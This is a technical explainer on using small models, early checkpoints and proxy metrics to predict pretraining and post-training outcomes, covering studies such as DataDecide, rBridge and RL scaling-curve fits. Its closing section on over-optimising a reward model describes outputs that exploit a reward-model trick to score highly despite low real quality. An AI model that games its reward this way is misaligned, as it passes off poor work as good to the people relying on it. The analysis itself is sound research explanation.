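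Before fine-tuning, more pretraining helped on every benchmark. After fine-tuning, the model pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did worse than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, by up to 3 percent on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, and by about 2 percent on the ARC science questions. Overall, it performed at the level of a model with half as much pretraining. The researchers call this catastrophic overtraining.

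These checkpoints came from a single run whose learning rate was still falling, which could have affected the comparison. Springer and colleagues therefore trained new models with 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero by the end of each run. When they fine-tuned these models with a fixed learning rate, those pretrained for longer lost more of what they had learned. At high enough learning rates, this eventually outweighed the benefit of the extra pretraining. Adding random noise to the parameters had the same effect.

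They explain the mechanism with a simple linear network that learns strong patterns in the data first and weaker ones later. Suppose the network has *d* dimensions, the noise has standard deviation γ, and the *n*-th pattern has strength σₙ. Learning that pattern changes the loss after the noise by at least

(2dγ² − σₙ) × σₙ

A strong pattern can make this negative, so learning it can still help. Once σₙ falls below 2dγ², learning each further pattern makes the disturbed network worse, because the pattern improves performance less than the noise reduces it.

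Fine-tuning with a lower learning rate reduces the damage, but the model may then learn the new task less well. In the experiments with 30-million-parameter models, choosing the best learning rate for the new task prevented the problem on some datasets but not others.

It isn't clear how much this matters for large models. The researchers saw no such decline in OLMo models with 7 billion parameters trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. But that is only about 430 tokens per parameter, while the decline in OLMo-1B began at around 2,500. If the decline depends on this ratio, a 7-billion-parameter model would need more than 17 trillion tokens to show it, which is not far above the 15 trillion used to train Llama-3-8B. The experiments also didn't cover reinforcement learning, which is a large part of post-training today.

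### When to rely on loss

Loss is probably good enough for choosing between architectures, optimisers or hyperparameter settings on a fixed body of text, and it is less noisy than most benchmarks. A developer can check this on small models by plotting their benchmark scores against their loss, as Lourie and colleagues did for the two normalisation designs. Abilities that ordinary text rarely exercises, such as finding a fact in a very long document, need their own tests.

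Pretraining loss alone is not enough for choosing training data. It is also risky to rely on loss alone when deciding how long to pretrain a small model that will be fine-tuned heavily. In that case, a developer can fine-tune several checkpoints from the same run and compare the results, which takes little compute compared with pretraining.

Predicting whether a company's next model will be able to do a particular job is harder than predicting its loss, because it requires a reliable curve for performance on that job. Nobody has found such a curve for many tasks.

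## Can small runs choose the training data?

Small runs are a fairly good guide to which training data is better. In the largest public test, results from small models identified the better of two text datasets about four times in five. But the large models in that test had only about a billion parameters, and there is very little public evidence on bigger ones.

Data choices are harder to test than architecture choices because changing the data changes what a given loss means, as the models trained on C4 and The Pile showed. The loss on the training text is even less useful. Repeated boilerplate is easy to predict, so a badly cleaned corpus can give a lower loss than a good one. Developers therefore rely more on benchmarks to compare data, but small models often score no better than chance.

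A developer also has many choices to test: which sources to include and in what proportions, how strictly to remove repeated text (deduplication), and how much to discard with a quality filter, a program that scores each document.

### DataDecide: 25 corpora at 14 sizes

Magnusson and colleagues built DataDecide to measure how often small runs lead to the right choice of training data. Some of its 25 corpora are well-known collections, such as C4 and Dolma. Others are variants, such as Dolma without code, mixtures of Dolma with a filtered web collection called DCLM, and versions that keep only the top 10 or 20 percent of documents according to a quality filter.

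The researchers trained models of 14 sizes on each of the 25 corpora, using three random seeds, for a total of 1,050 models. The seed set the initial parameters and the order of the text. Full runs at every size used about 100 training tokens per parameter, but the second and third runs stopped early for models below 1 billion parameters. The project took about 820,000 H100 GPU-hours, roughly three times as many as the final run of Hugging Face's SmolLM3.

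The target was the average accuracy of the three largest models on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. The table shows the compute for some of the model sizes, calculated with the usual formula.

| Model | Training tokens | Compute, as a share of one 1B run |
|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 0.4 billion | 0.001% |
| 10 million | 1 billion | 0.008% |
| 90 million | 9.8 billion | 0.8% |
| 150 million | 15 billion | 1.9% |
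| 530 million | 53 billion | 24% |
| 1 billion | 100 billion | 100% |

Ranking the corpora by the benchmark scores of the 150-million-parameter models identified the better corpus in about 80 percent of pairs, a share called the decision accuracy. Testing all 25 corpora at that size takes about half the compute of a single 1-billion-parameter run. Decision accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the compute. An unfinished run of a larger model was about as informative as a finished run of a smaller one with the same compute.

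Individual benchmarks varied widely around the average. Small models could predict the ranking on ARC Easy with a hundred-thousandth of the target's compute. On HellaSwag, their predictions were not useful below a certain amount of compute, but improved steadily above it. BoolQ was the worst case, because the only models that predicted its ranking better than chance were partly trained copies of the target models.

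### Why scaling laws did no better

Ranking corpora at one small model size can lead to the wrong choice for a large model, because corpus A may be better for small models and corpus B for large ones. Fitting a scaling law for each corpus could in principle predict the size at which B overtakes A.

Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of forecasting accuracy from compute. Their standard method is a simpler version of Bhagia and colleagues' method, which predicts loss from compute and then accuracy from loss. The others changed the number of fitted constants, left out early checkpoints or predicted accuracy directly from compute. At best, these methods matched the decision accuracy of a single-size ranking that used the same compute.

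The standard scaling law, fitted to models of every size below 1 billion parameters, gave predictions that were off by only 3.1 percentage points on average, but many of the corpora differ by less than that. A scaling law also needs runs at several sizes, and a developer could use that compute for one larger run instead.

The researchers often saw the corpora's trends cross, although they struggled to tell real crossovers from noise. A better scaling law than the eight baselines tested here might therefore still beat the simple ranking.

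### Measuring probabilities instead of right answers

The smallest models became much more useful when the researchers scored them by the probability they gave to the correct answer instead of by the number of right answers. With this kind of measure, decision accuracy exceeded 80 percent on MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and two programming benchmarks with only 0.01 percent of the target's compute, which is roughly the compute needed to train the 10-million-parameter model in the table.

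Adding up the probabilities of all the answer options, including the wrong ones, worked about as well. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that the total reflects how familiar a model is with the subject. Wrong answers to a biology question still contain biological terms, so a model trained on a corpus with little biology will assign them all low probabilities.

If so, these measures are better at showing which corpus covers the right subjects than at showing which one teaches a model to choose between plausible answers. That would fit the finding that ordinary accuracy tended to overtake the probability measures as the proxies came within a factor of ten of the target's compute, and that some of the probability measures got worse.

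The method failed on two mathematics benchmarks, where decision accuracy stayed close to chance. It rose above 80 percent only when the researchers also judged the large models by the probability of the correct answer. This is another reason to doubt Heineman and colleagues' high figure for competition mathematics.

### A small change in learning rate can reverse the ranking

DataDecide used the same hyperparameters for every corpus at a given model size, but those settings may suit one corpus better than another. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang and colleagues point out that companies often have one team choose the data and another tune the hyperparameters for it. The developer therefore wants the corpus that does best after tuning, which may not be the one that does best at fixed settings.

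In one experiment, researchers compared DCLM with a variant that has stricter limits on repeated phrases. They trained a model with 125 million parameters on each corpus at two similar learning rates, both reasonable choices in practice. DCLM had better validation loss and a better average score on five benchmarks at the lower rate, but the stricter variant did better at the slightly higher rate.

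A single training step shows how this can happen. The step moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss on some training text, by a distance proportional to the learning rate η. The validation loss changes by approximately

−aη + ½cη²

Here *a* measures how well that direction also suits the validation text, and *c* measures how sharply the validation loss curves upward along it. The second term is the penalty for taking too long a step. Suppose corpus A has *a* = 1 and *c* = 1, and corpus B has *a* = 0.9 and *c* = 0.6, in arbitrary units.

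| Learning rate | Drop in loss with A | Drop in loss with B | Better corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.087 | A |
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 | Tie |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.600 | B |

Wang and colleagues recommend training proxy models with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual, which for language models means about 0.00001 to 0.000001. The squared term then almost disappears. These models learn too slowly to be useful themselves, but the developer only needs their ranking.

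The formula explains why rankings change, but it doesn't show that the ranking at a tiny learning rate is the right one. If each corpus in the example got its own best learning rate, the drop would be a²/2c, which is 0.50 for A and about 0.68 for B. B would win after tuning, although A wins at every small rate. The researchers have a proof for random-feature models, which are much simpler networks where only the last layer learns. For language models, the support for tiny learning rates comes from experiments.

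### How well the remedy worked

The experiments covered 23 corpora, which differed in their sources, filtering or deduplication. The proxies had 70 or 125 million parameters, and the main target models had 774 million or 1 billion. The researchers tuned the target model separately for each corpus, choosing from six learning rates, four batch sizes and three weight decays. The project took more than 20,000 training runs.

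Lower learning rates raised the Spearman correlation from below 0.75 to above 0.92. If the scores follow a joint normal distribution, this corresponds to a rise in decision accuracy from about 78 to 88 percent. The accuracy at standard learning rates is therefore similar to DataDecide's 80 percent, although the corpora and the measures of quality differ.

At standard learning rates, a developer who trained full-scale models on only the few corpora the proxy ranked highest could end up with a validation loss more than 0.25 above the best available. The differences in loss between most architectures or optimisers are much smaller.

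Tiny learning rates also made the results less noisy and allowed shorter runs. The correlation was already above 0.95 after about 27 percent of the usual training steps.

Wang and colleagues checked their explanation by measuring the first term of the formula directly and adding it up over the first 2,000 steps. At high learning rates, this sum still correlated at about 0.88 with the tuned large models' ranking, while the small model's actual loss correlated at less than 0.4. This supports the idea that the larger steps were hiding useful information about the data.

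The choice of validation text may have made the task easier. The researchers measured loss on The Pile, and 10 of the 23 corpora were made from parts of The Pile. Training with a tiny learning rate mainly shows how closely the training text resembles the validation text, which is easier to detect than whether the training text makes a model more capable. But rankings on the five benchmarks also generally improved, so resemblance to The Pile can't fully explain the result.

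A comparison of web-page mixtures shows how much the validation text matters. A filter rated the pages by how closely their language resembled Wikipedia's. A mixture with 30 percent low-rated text looked best at a learning rate of 0.003, but with a tuned learning rate the best mixture had 50 percent, the most of any tested. The validation text came from the Pile, which contains only a little Wikipedia, so a filter that favours Wikipedia's style discards text that helps a model predict the rest. A developer who measured loss on encyclopaedia articles might well have reached the opposite conclusion.

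### The influence of data at different sizes

Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, report more favourable results for small runs. They trained models of several sizes on ten kinds of text and measured their loss on six test sets. The losses of small models correlated closely with those of a 760-million-parameter model, even when the small models used about a hundredth of the compute. At 1/370 of the compute, the correlation remained high on four test sets but weakened on SQuAD and TriviaQA, both made up of factual questions.

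Some small models' accuracy was no better than chance on HellaSwag and COPA (a test of cause and effect), but their losses still tracked the large model's. This agrees with DataDecide's finding that probabilities contain information that accuracy misses.

These results are probably compatible with the reversals that Wang and colleagues found. Khaddaj's ten kinds of text were very different from one another, including books, scientific articles, Wikipedia, Markdown files and a selection made deliberately to harm the model. Wang's corpora included several that were very similar, such as mixtures whose proportions differed by 10 percentage points. Suppose the corpora's losses range from 3 to 5 and the choice of learning rate moves each one by up to 0.05. The correlation between the small and large models' losses could still be close to 1, even if two corpora only 0.03 apart switched ranks.

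Small runs can therefore identify a clearly bad corpus under almost any reasonable settings. The learning rate matters when a developer is choosing between good candidates, which is probably more common at a company that has cleaned its data for years.

Choosing individual documents seems to need a larger proxy than choosing between whole corpora. Khaddaj and colleagues used small models to estimate how much each training example would help on a particular task, then trained a 760-million-parameter model on the best examples. Their selection beat a random one with every proxy they tried, but the benefit began to shrink once the proxy used less than about a quarter of the large model's training compute.

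By the paper's estimates, scoring the whole pool of 80 million examples with a 125-million-parameter proxy also takes about six times as much compute as training the 760-million-parameter model. The procedure saves compute only if the final model is much larger or the developer can reuse the scores.

### Scoring small models on a stronger model's reasoning

Small models rarely solve hard reasoning problems, so their scores can't show which corpus would make a large model better at them. Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, propose a method called rBridge that measures how well a small model can follow someone else's reasoning:

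1. A frontier model solves each benchmark problem and writes out its reasoning.
2. The small model reads the problem and this reasoning, and the researcher records the loss on each token.
3. The researcher weights each token by how confident the frontier model was in it, so that arbitrary choices of wording or layout count for less.
4. The average of these weighted losses is the small model's score, with lower being better.

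Written-out reasoning resembles pretraining text more closely than a benchmark's official answers do. On five benchmarks, replacing the official answers with this reasoning cut a small model's average loss by about 75 percent. Collecting the reasoning costs less than $10 per benchmark.

Koh and colleagues tested the method in three ways:

| Small models | Large models | Training data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
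| 4 to 98 million parameters | 1.2 billion | DataDecide's 25 corpora | Up to 80.8% decision accuracy |
| 1 billion | 13 and 32 billion | Growing amounts of one corpus | Explained 87% and 83% of the variation in scores |
| 1 billion | 7 billion | Two corpora | Right choice on all 5 benchmarks |

The first test is the most relevant to choosing data. In it, rBridge reached the same decision accuracy as older measures with at least 100 times less compute. But the test covered only ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA, because the target models were too small for harder reasoning benchmarks.

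The second test used much larger models and did include harder benchmarks, such as competition mathematics. rBridge was a big improvement on the small model's own accuracy, which explained only about 30 percent of the variation in the 13-billion-parameter model's scores. However, every point on the curve came from the same corpus, at a different stage of training. The test therefore shows that rBridge can track progress as a model trains for longer, but not that it can tell two datasets apart.

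Most of the improvement came from using the frontier model's reasoning, which explained 86.7 percent of the variation for the 13-billion-parameter model without the weights and 87.4 percent with them.

The third test did compare datasets at a larger scale. Each model trained on 1 trillion tokens, and rBridge correctly predicted which corpus would score higher on all five benchmarks. However, it overestimated the second corpus's CommonsenseQA score by nearly 10 points. The five correct predictions are also weaker evidence than they seem, because there were only two corpora and one was better on four of the benchmarks.

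### Eighty ways to score the same text

*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, published in May 2026, extends this idea. The small model again reads an expert's solution, which a person or another model may have written. At each token, the researchers calculate ten quantities, such as how highly the model ranked the expert's token or how uncertain it was. They average each quantity with eight sets of weights, which gives 80 proxy metrics:

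score = Σ wₜmₜ / Σ wₜ

Here *m* is the quantity at token *t* and *w* is its weight. The best metric for choosing data was how often the expert's token was among the model's five most likely tokens, with common tokens counting for more. Suppose the next three tokens in the solution are the model's first, fourth and thirtieth choices, with weights of 5, 3 and 2. The first two are in the top five, so the score is (5 + 3)/10 = 0.8.

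On DataDecide's corpora, this metric reached a decision accuracy above 85 percent with models of only 4 million parameters. Ranking by benchmark accuracy took about 10,000 times as much compute to match that. Unlike rBridge, the metric doesn't require the expert's probabilities, so it can use solutions written by people or by closed models that return only text.

The winner's curse probably makes the 85 percent too optimistic, because the researchers picked the best of 80 metrics after seeing how they performed on these corpora. Another experiment in the paper, which ranked 18 published models on six hard reasoning benchmarks, suggests how large the effect can be. The best single metric had an average Spearman correlation of 0.62 when the researchers chose it using all the results, but 0.54 when they chose it on some benchmarks and tested it on others. The best metric for ranking models also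 differed from the best one for choosing data, so a developer with new corpora can't be sure which to use.

Combining the metrics worked much better, with a correlation of 0.81 on benchmarks left out of the fitting. In the same test, rBridge had a correlation of only 0.33, slightly lower than ordinary loss on web text. But rBridge is designed to compare pretraining data, and these models came from different families and had different post-training, so its poor result here doesn't invalidate its good result on DataDecide.

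The researchers also used early checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, to forecast its final benchmark scores after about 18 times as much training. Their metrics' forecasts were typically off by 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from loss. But the metrics gave the best forecast on only five of ten benchmarks, and on ARC Easy they were off by 4.9 points while the loss forecast was off by 0.1. All the checkpoints came from a single training run, as in rBridge's second test, so this is evidence about forecasting a model's progress, not about choosing training data.

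### Beyond a billion parameters

DataDecide's largest models each took about 7 × 10²⁰ FLOP to train, and MiniMax's M2 took roughly 2,500 times as much. That jump is much bigger than the one from 150 million to 1 billion parameters, where one in five choices based on small runs was already wrong. Nobody has published a similar test with dozens of corpora at frontier scale, because each corpus would need its own full-sized model.

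Larger models also need different benchmarks. DataDecide's ten benchmarks are mostly easy for a modern frontier model. Developers of these models care more about difficult mathematics, long programming tasks and other abilities that a billion-parameter model barely has. The best corpus for answering simple science questions may not be the best for those abilities. The researchers tested the May 2026 metrics on hard reasoning problems and on choosing data, but never on choosing data for hard reasoning.

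Small runs can also favor a filter that leaves too little text for a large model. Suppose a strict filter keeps 1 trillion tokens out of 10 trillion. A small model trained on 100 billion tokens benefits from the higher quality without repeating any documents. A frontier model trained on 15 trillion tokens would have to repeat the filtered text 15 times, and might do better with a looser filter. Wang and colleagues tested only training that uses each document once, and say that designing small runs for repeated data is an open problem.

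Koh and colleagues suggest choosing data in two stages, using very small models to remove the weak candidates and larger ones to compare the rest. At DataDecide's sizes, testing 25 corpora with 10-million-parameter models and five finalists with 150-million-parameter models would take about a tenth of the compute of one target run. The finalists would probably be close in quality, which is when noise and an unsuitable learning rate are most likely to distort the comparison. A developer should therefore use most of the compute for the second stage, including some runs with separately tuned hyperparameters.

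## What can stand in for a full post-training run?

No cheap test can stand in for all of post-training, but several can stand in for parts of it. A fine-tuned model's chance of solving a problem at least once in many attempts is a good predictor of its performance after reinforcement learning. The first half of a stable reinforcement-learning run can often predict the second half. Most of this evidence comes from mathematics, where a program can check the answers. Some well-known gains appeared in only one family of models.

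### The stages and their proxies

Post-training for reasoning models usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from worked solutions, often written by a stronger model. Some developers then train it on pairs of better and worse answers. Reinforcement learning comes last. In a common method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), each step works like this:

1. The model writes a group of answers to each problem, often 16.
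2. A program or another model scores every answer.
3. The training software subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, which gives the answer's advantage. Many versions also rescale the result.
4. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and 4 of the 16 answers are right. The average is 0.25, so the right answers have an advantage of 0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

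This writing and scoring takes a lot of compute. Reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1-Zero took 100,000 GPU-hours, nearly 4 percent as much compute as its pretraining. Developers have four main substitutes for a full run.

| Proxy | What it replaces | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Score after fine-tuning | Score after reinforcement learning | The best fine-tuned model may improve least afterwards |
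| Accuracy of a reward model | Quality of the answers after training with it | Training may favour the answers it overrates |
| First part of a run | End of the run | The early leader may level off sooner |
| Smaller model | Full-sized model | The two may respond differently to the same training |

### High fine-tuning scores can mislead

Many companies have one team for fine-tuning and another for reinforcement learning, and the fine-tuning team tries to hand over the model with the best benchmark scores. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, used more than a million GPU-hours to test whether scores after fine-tuning predict scores after reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned models in many ways, trained them with reinforcement learning and averaged the results over seven maths benchmarks. In one experiment with Llama3-8B, the score after fine-tuning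 explained only 43 percent of the variation in the final score.

Repeating examples was one cause. Mistral-NeMo-12B's fine-tuning score kept rising for up to four passes through the data, but its score after reinforcement learning stopped improving beyond two. The OLMo-1B experiments showed that extra pretraining can do similar harm. Training on the shortest solutions also raised the fine-tuning score quickly but led to a worse final model than training on a random selection. Short solutions resemble what the model already writes, so the model learns them easily but probably gains less from them.

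Kang and colleagues found two better predictors. One is the loss on worked solutions that the model hasn't trained on, which rises when the model starts to memorise its training examples. The other is Pass@64, the chance that at least one of 64 answers to a problem is right. The ordinary score, Pass@1, uses one answer per problem.

Suppose one model solves the same 60 percent of problems every time and never solves the rest, while another has a 30 percent chance of solving each problem. The first has the better Pass@1, 60 percent against 30. But the first model can't learn anything from GRPO, because all the answers in each group, sampled for the same problem, get the same score. The second model's Pass@64 is almost 100 percent, and nearly every group contains both right and wrong answers to learn from.

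To estimate Pass@k, a researcher collects *n* answers to a problem, counts the *c* right ones and calculates

Pass@k = 1 − (n−c choose k) / (n choose k)

With 4 right answers out of 256, Pass@1 is 1.6 percent and Pass@64 is 69 percent.

The table shows the Spearman correlation between each predictor and the result after reinforcement learning.

| What differed in fine-tuning | Model | Pass@1 | Loss on unseen solutions | Pass@64 |
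|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and passes | Llama3-8B | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Number of examples and passes | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Llama3-8B | 0.69 | – | 0.94 |
| Choice of examples | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.70 | – | 0.98 |

The loss has no entries for the choice of examples because, as in pretraining, loss isn't a fair way to compare models trained on different data.

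Measuring pass@64 takes more compute than an ordinary score, since the researchers collected 256 answers per problem, but far less than the reinforcement-learning runs, which took up to five days each. Pass@64 may not help with every model. Qwen3-4B reached about the same final score however many examples it was fine-tuned on, which left no differences to predict, and the researchers left it out of these correlations. They also tested only mathematics and GRPO.

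### Extrapolating the start of a run

A developer who has chosen a fine-tuned model still has to choose a recipe for reinforcement learning, such as the batch size, the length of the answers and the formula for the updates. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, compared recipes by fitting a curve to the early part of each run. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters that was learning to solve maths problems. Every 100 steps, they measured its pass rate on 1,000 problems outside the training set, with 16 answers to each. The curve is S-shaped:

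R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the pass rate after C GPU-hours, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling, which the curve approaches with unlimited training. C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. A recipe can therefore be better by having a higher ceiling or by approaching the same ceiling with less compute.

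For their longest run, the researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, excluding the first 1,500, when the pass rate rises too quickly to fit the pattern. The results stayed close to the forecast as the run continued to 100,000 GPU-hours. A fit to the first 16,000 GPU-hours of training a larger mixture-of-experts model, Llama-4 Scout, also stayed accurate up to 45,000 GPU-hours.

These forecasts extrapolate to two to three times the compute of the fitted part, whereas Marin's pretraining forecast extrapolated to 300 times. Half of a run is a lot of compute for a proxy, but it is enough to decide whether to finish the run.

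The choice of curve matters as much here as it does in pretraining. A power law fitted to data from the same 50,000 GPU-hours predicted that the pass rate would reach 100 percent, but it levelled off near 65 percent. Leaving out more of the early data lowered the power law's predicted ceiling to 74 percent, while the S-shaped curve's prediction stayed at 64.5 percent.

### Why an early leader can end lower

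Khatri's fitted values include a clear case of one recipe overtaking another. With a batch size of 768, the ceiling was 0.610 and C_mid was 2,542 GPU-hours. With a batch size of 2,048, the ceiling was 0.645 but C_mid was 10,909 GPU-hours. The table applies the formula to these values and the fitted exponents of 1.92 and 1.70, assuming that both runs start from a pass rate of 0.35.

| GPU-hours | Pass rate, batch size 768 | Pass rate, batch size 2,048 |
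|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| 16,000 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| 50,000 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| 100,000 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

The curves for the two batch sizes cross at about 34,000 GPU-hours. A developer who compared them after 4,000, about the length of the researchers' first round of tests, would see the smaller batch far ahead. Letting the model write longer answers also slowed progress at first but raised the ceiling.

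Khatri and colleagues recommend choosing the recipe with the higher ceiling and treating efficiency as secondary. But the ceiling is the hardest part of the curve to estimate early. When C is far below C_mid, the formula is approximately

R(C) ≈ R₀ + (A − R₀) × (C/C_mid)^B

Doubling both A − R₀ and C_mid^B leaves this unchanged, so a high, distant ceiling fits the start of a run just as well as a lower, closer one. For this reason, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) uses a straight line, in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount to the score, instead of estimating a ceiling from short runs.

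Small differences between ceilings also mean little. Three runs of the same recipe gave ceilings that varied by up to 0.015 in either direction, so the researchers treat 0.02 as the margin of error. When they reversed one design choice at a time in their final recipe, nearly all the ceilings fell within that margin, and the choices mostly affected efficiency.

A smooth curve cannot predict a training collapse. The recipe that Khatri's team started with became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than 10 percent of answers were hitting the length limit. The researchers recommend watching for this warning sign, which takes almost no compute to track.

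### Later tests of the forecasts

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested both the S-shaped curve and the straight line on Qwen3-14B. They fitted each to the first 200 steps, then trained to step 350, using nearly twice the compute in total. Over the first 200 steps, the two were often almost indistinguishable, so a developer could not have known from the early data alone which forecast to trust. After that, a run on maths problems stayed closer to the straight line, while a run on maths and programming levelled off as the S-shaped curve predicted.

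They also judged the runs on a wider range of benchmarks than Khatri's team used for its curves. The forecasts were reliable for mathematics but much less so for programming and planning. Khatri's team had seen a related problem: runs with small batches stopped improving on outside benchmarks while their pass rate on problems similar to the training problems kept rising.

A much broader test gave worse results. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 682 real training runs and tried to predict each one from its first 20 percent. Forecasts were scored on a scale where 0 means no better than repeating the last measured value and 1 means perfect. The best curve-fitting method in the main comparison scored 0.62 on loss curves from pretraining and fine-tuning, but only 0.13 on rewards from reinforcement learning. The best language model, which could also read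 a run's settings, description and code, scored 0.43 on rewards. No method reliably identified runs that would fail.

The two sets of results are probably compatible. Khatri's team fitted curves to half of each run, used a recipe chosen for its stability and averaged 16,000 answers for each measurement. Zhao's reinforcement-learning runs came from more than 20 repositories from laboratories and papers, and their curves were much noisier. A developer with an untested recipe is probably closer to Zhao's situation.

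Zhao and colleagues also made a set of runs in which a code change took effect only after the early part that predictors could see. Two language models that read a description of the change ranked all 36 pairs of runs correctly, while picking the run that was ahead at that point was right 46 percent of the time. Early results are a poor guide when the training recipe will change later, for instance when a schedule brings in harder problems.

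### Testing on a smaller model

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, looked for a law that connects small models to large ones. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on maths problems and fitted this formula:

log L = −k(N) × log C + E(N), where k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀/N)

L is the share of test problems the model gets wrong, N is its number of parameters and C is the training compute. The slope k is how quickly the model improves as compute increases. If k is 0.1, ten times the compute cuts the errors by about a fifth. k rises with model size toward a limit, K_max.

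Using models with up to 32 billion parameters, the researchers accurately predicted the slope for the 72-billion-parameter model. The same formula also fitted Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning on mathematics changes smoothly with model size, but the prediction covers only a 2.25-fold increase. The formula has no ceiling, so it implies that errors will eventually disappear. A power law did badly on Khatri's longest run, so Tan's law probably describes only the period of fast improvement.

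Some of Tan's results would have been hard to see in small models. At first, the 32-billion-parameter model did better than the 72-billion one for the same compute, because it could take more training steps. After training on mathematics, the larger models got worse at a set of logic puzzles.

How performance is measured can matter as much as the size of the model. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) made accurate predictions for runs with up to 100 times more compute, but it tested two video games, not language models. An Elo score, a rating like the one used in chess, was much easier to predict than the average points per game. Nobody seems to have shown accurate predictions across a similar increase in compute for reinforcement learning of a large language model.

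### Gains that appeared in one model family

Researchers often test new methods on Qwen models, which are freely available in many sizes, but gains on Qwen may not carry over to other models. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, reports that Shao and colleagues (2025) raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, by 21.4 percentage points with random rewards and 29.1 with correct ones. With random rewards, Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer competition.

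If the developer of a useless reward had tested it only on Qwen and MATH-500, it would have looked like a success. The review describes three competing explanations:

- GRPO limits how far one update can change a token's probability, which researchers call clipping. With random rewards, clipping may strengthen habits the model already has, and Qwen has a useful habit of reasoning in the style of computer code.
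- Qwen may have seen the test problems during pretraining. Given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6 percent of them, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama3.1-8B.
- Strong models may improve under random rewards whatever their family. Supporters of this view have found such gains outside Qwen and calculate that the effect of clipping is too small to explain them.

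*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) supports the second explanation, arguing that this training switches the model from reasoning to recalling stored answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points out that the studies used different prompts and that Qwen's maths models are very sensitive to them. A prompt that lowers the starting score can make the gain from training look larger.

The starting model and the prompt can matter even when neither the reward nor the question contains any information. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gave an OLMo-2 model random rewards for its answers to strings of random tokens. The final accuracy differed greatly depending on whether a normal maths instruction came before the string.

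A developer can partly guard against this by running a control with random rewards. In the Qwen experiment, comparing against this control would have reduced the apparent benefit of correct rewards from 29.1 points to 7.7. Testing a second model family also helps, though the two families may give conflicting results. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B on the same 48,000 maths problems. Both models improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better and the other got worse.

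### Gains smaller than the noise

Two runs of the same recipe can also differ by more than the effect a researcher is looking for. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes fine-tuning a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek, with three runs that differed only in their random seed. Scores varied more between seeds than after any change to the data or recipe. But all three models reasoned entirely in Greek and at about the same length, so a single run would have been enough to measure those two properties.

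Random choices during testing add more noise. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that the same model's score on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, could vary by up to 15 percentage points between random seeds.

Results in other experiments vary much less between seeds. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) compared three rules for choosing which tests to use when scoring a model's programs during reinforcement learning. The standard deviation between seeds was about 0.7 to 1 percentage point for a 7-billion-parameter model and at most about 0.5 for one with 32 billion. Even with so little noise, two of the rules had nearly identical scores at the larger size, 61.7 and 61.6 percent. A developer who recorded only the pass rate would have missed that the rules differed clearly in whether programs failed because of wrong answers or because they used too much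 time or memory.

### Over-optimising a reward model

When no program can check an answer, developers often train a reward model to predict which of two answers people would prefer. They can test it with little compute by counting how often it scores the preferred answer higher. This is a form of decision accuracy, but it covers ordinary pairs of answers, whereas reinforcement learning favors the answers with the highest scores, where the reward model's mistakes are concentrated.

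An invented example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the quality of a model's answers is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the reward model gives nearly every answer a score equal to its real quality. One answer in a thousand contains a trick that earns a score of 5, although its real quality is −2. This reward model picks the better of two random answers about 99.8 percent of the time. Suppose the developer then generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

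| Answers generated | Average score of the chosen answer | Its average real quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 64 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| 256 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 1,024 | 4.4 | −0.1 |

The score keeps rising, but past a certain point real quality falls, because the selected answer is increasingly likely to be one that scores well because of a trick. Researchers call this over-optimisation, and it is a version of the winner's curse. Reinforcement learning can also cause it, by making such tricks more common.

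How far a developer can safely optimise depends partly on the amount of preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) derives a simple rule from a theoretical model, in which the real gain grows in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

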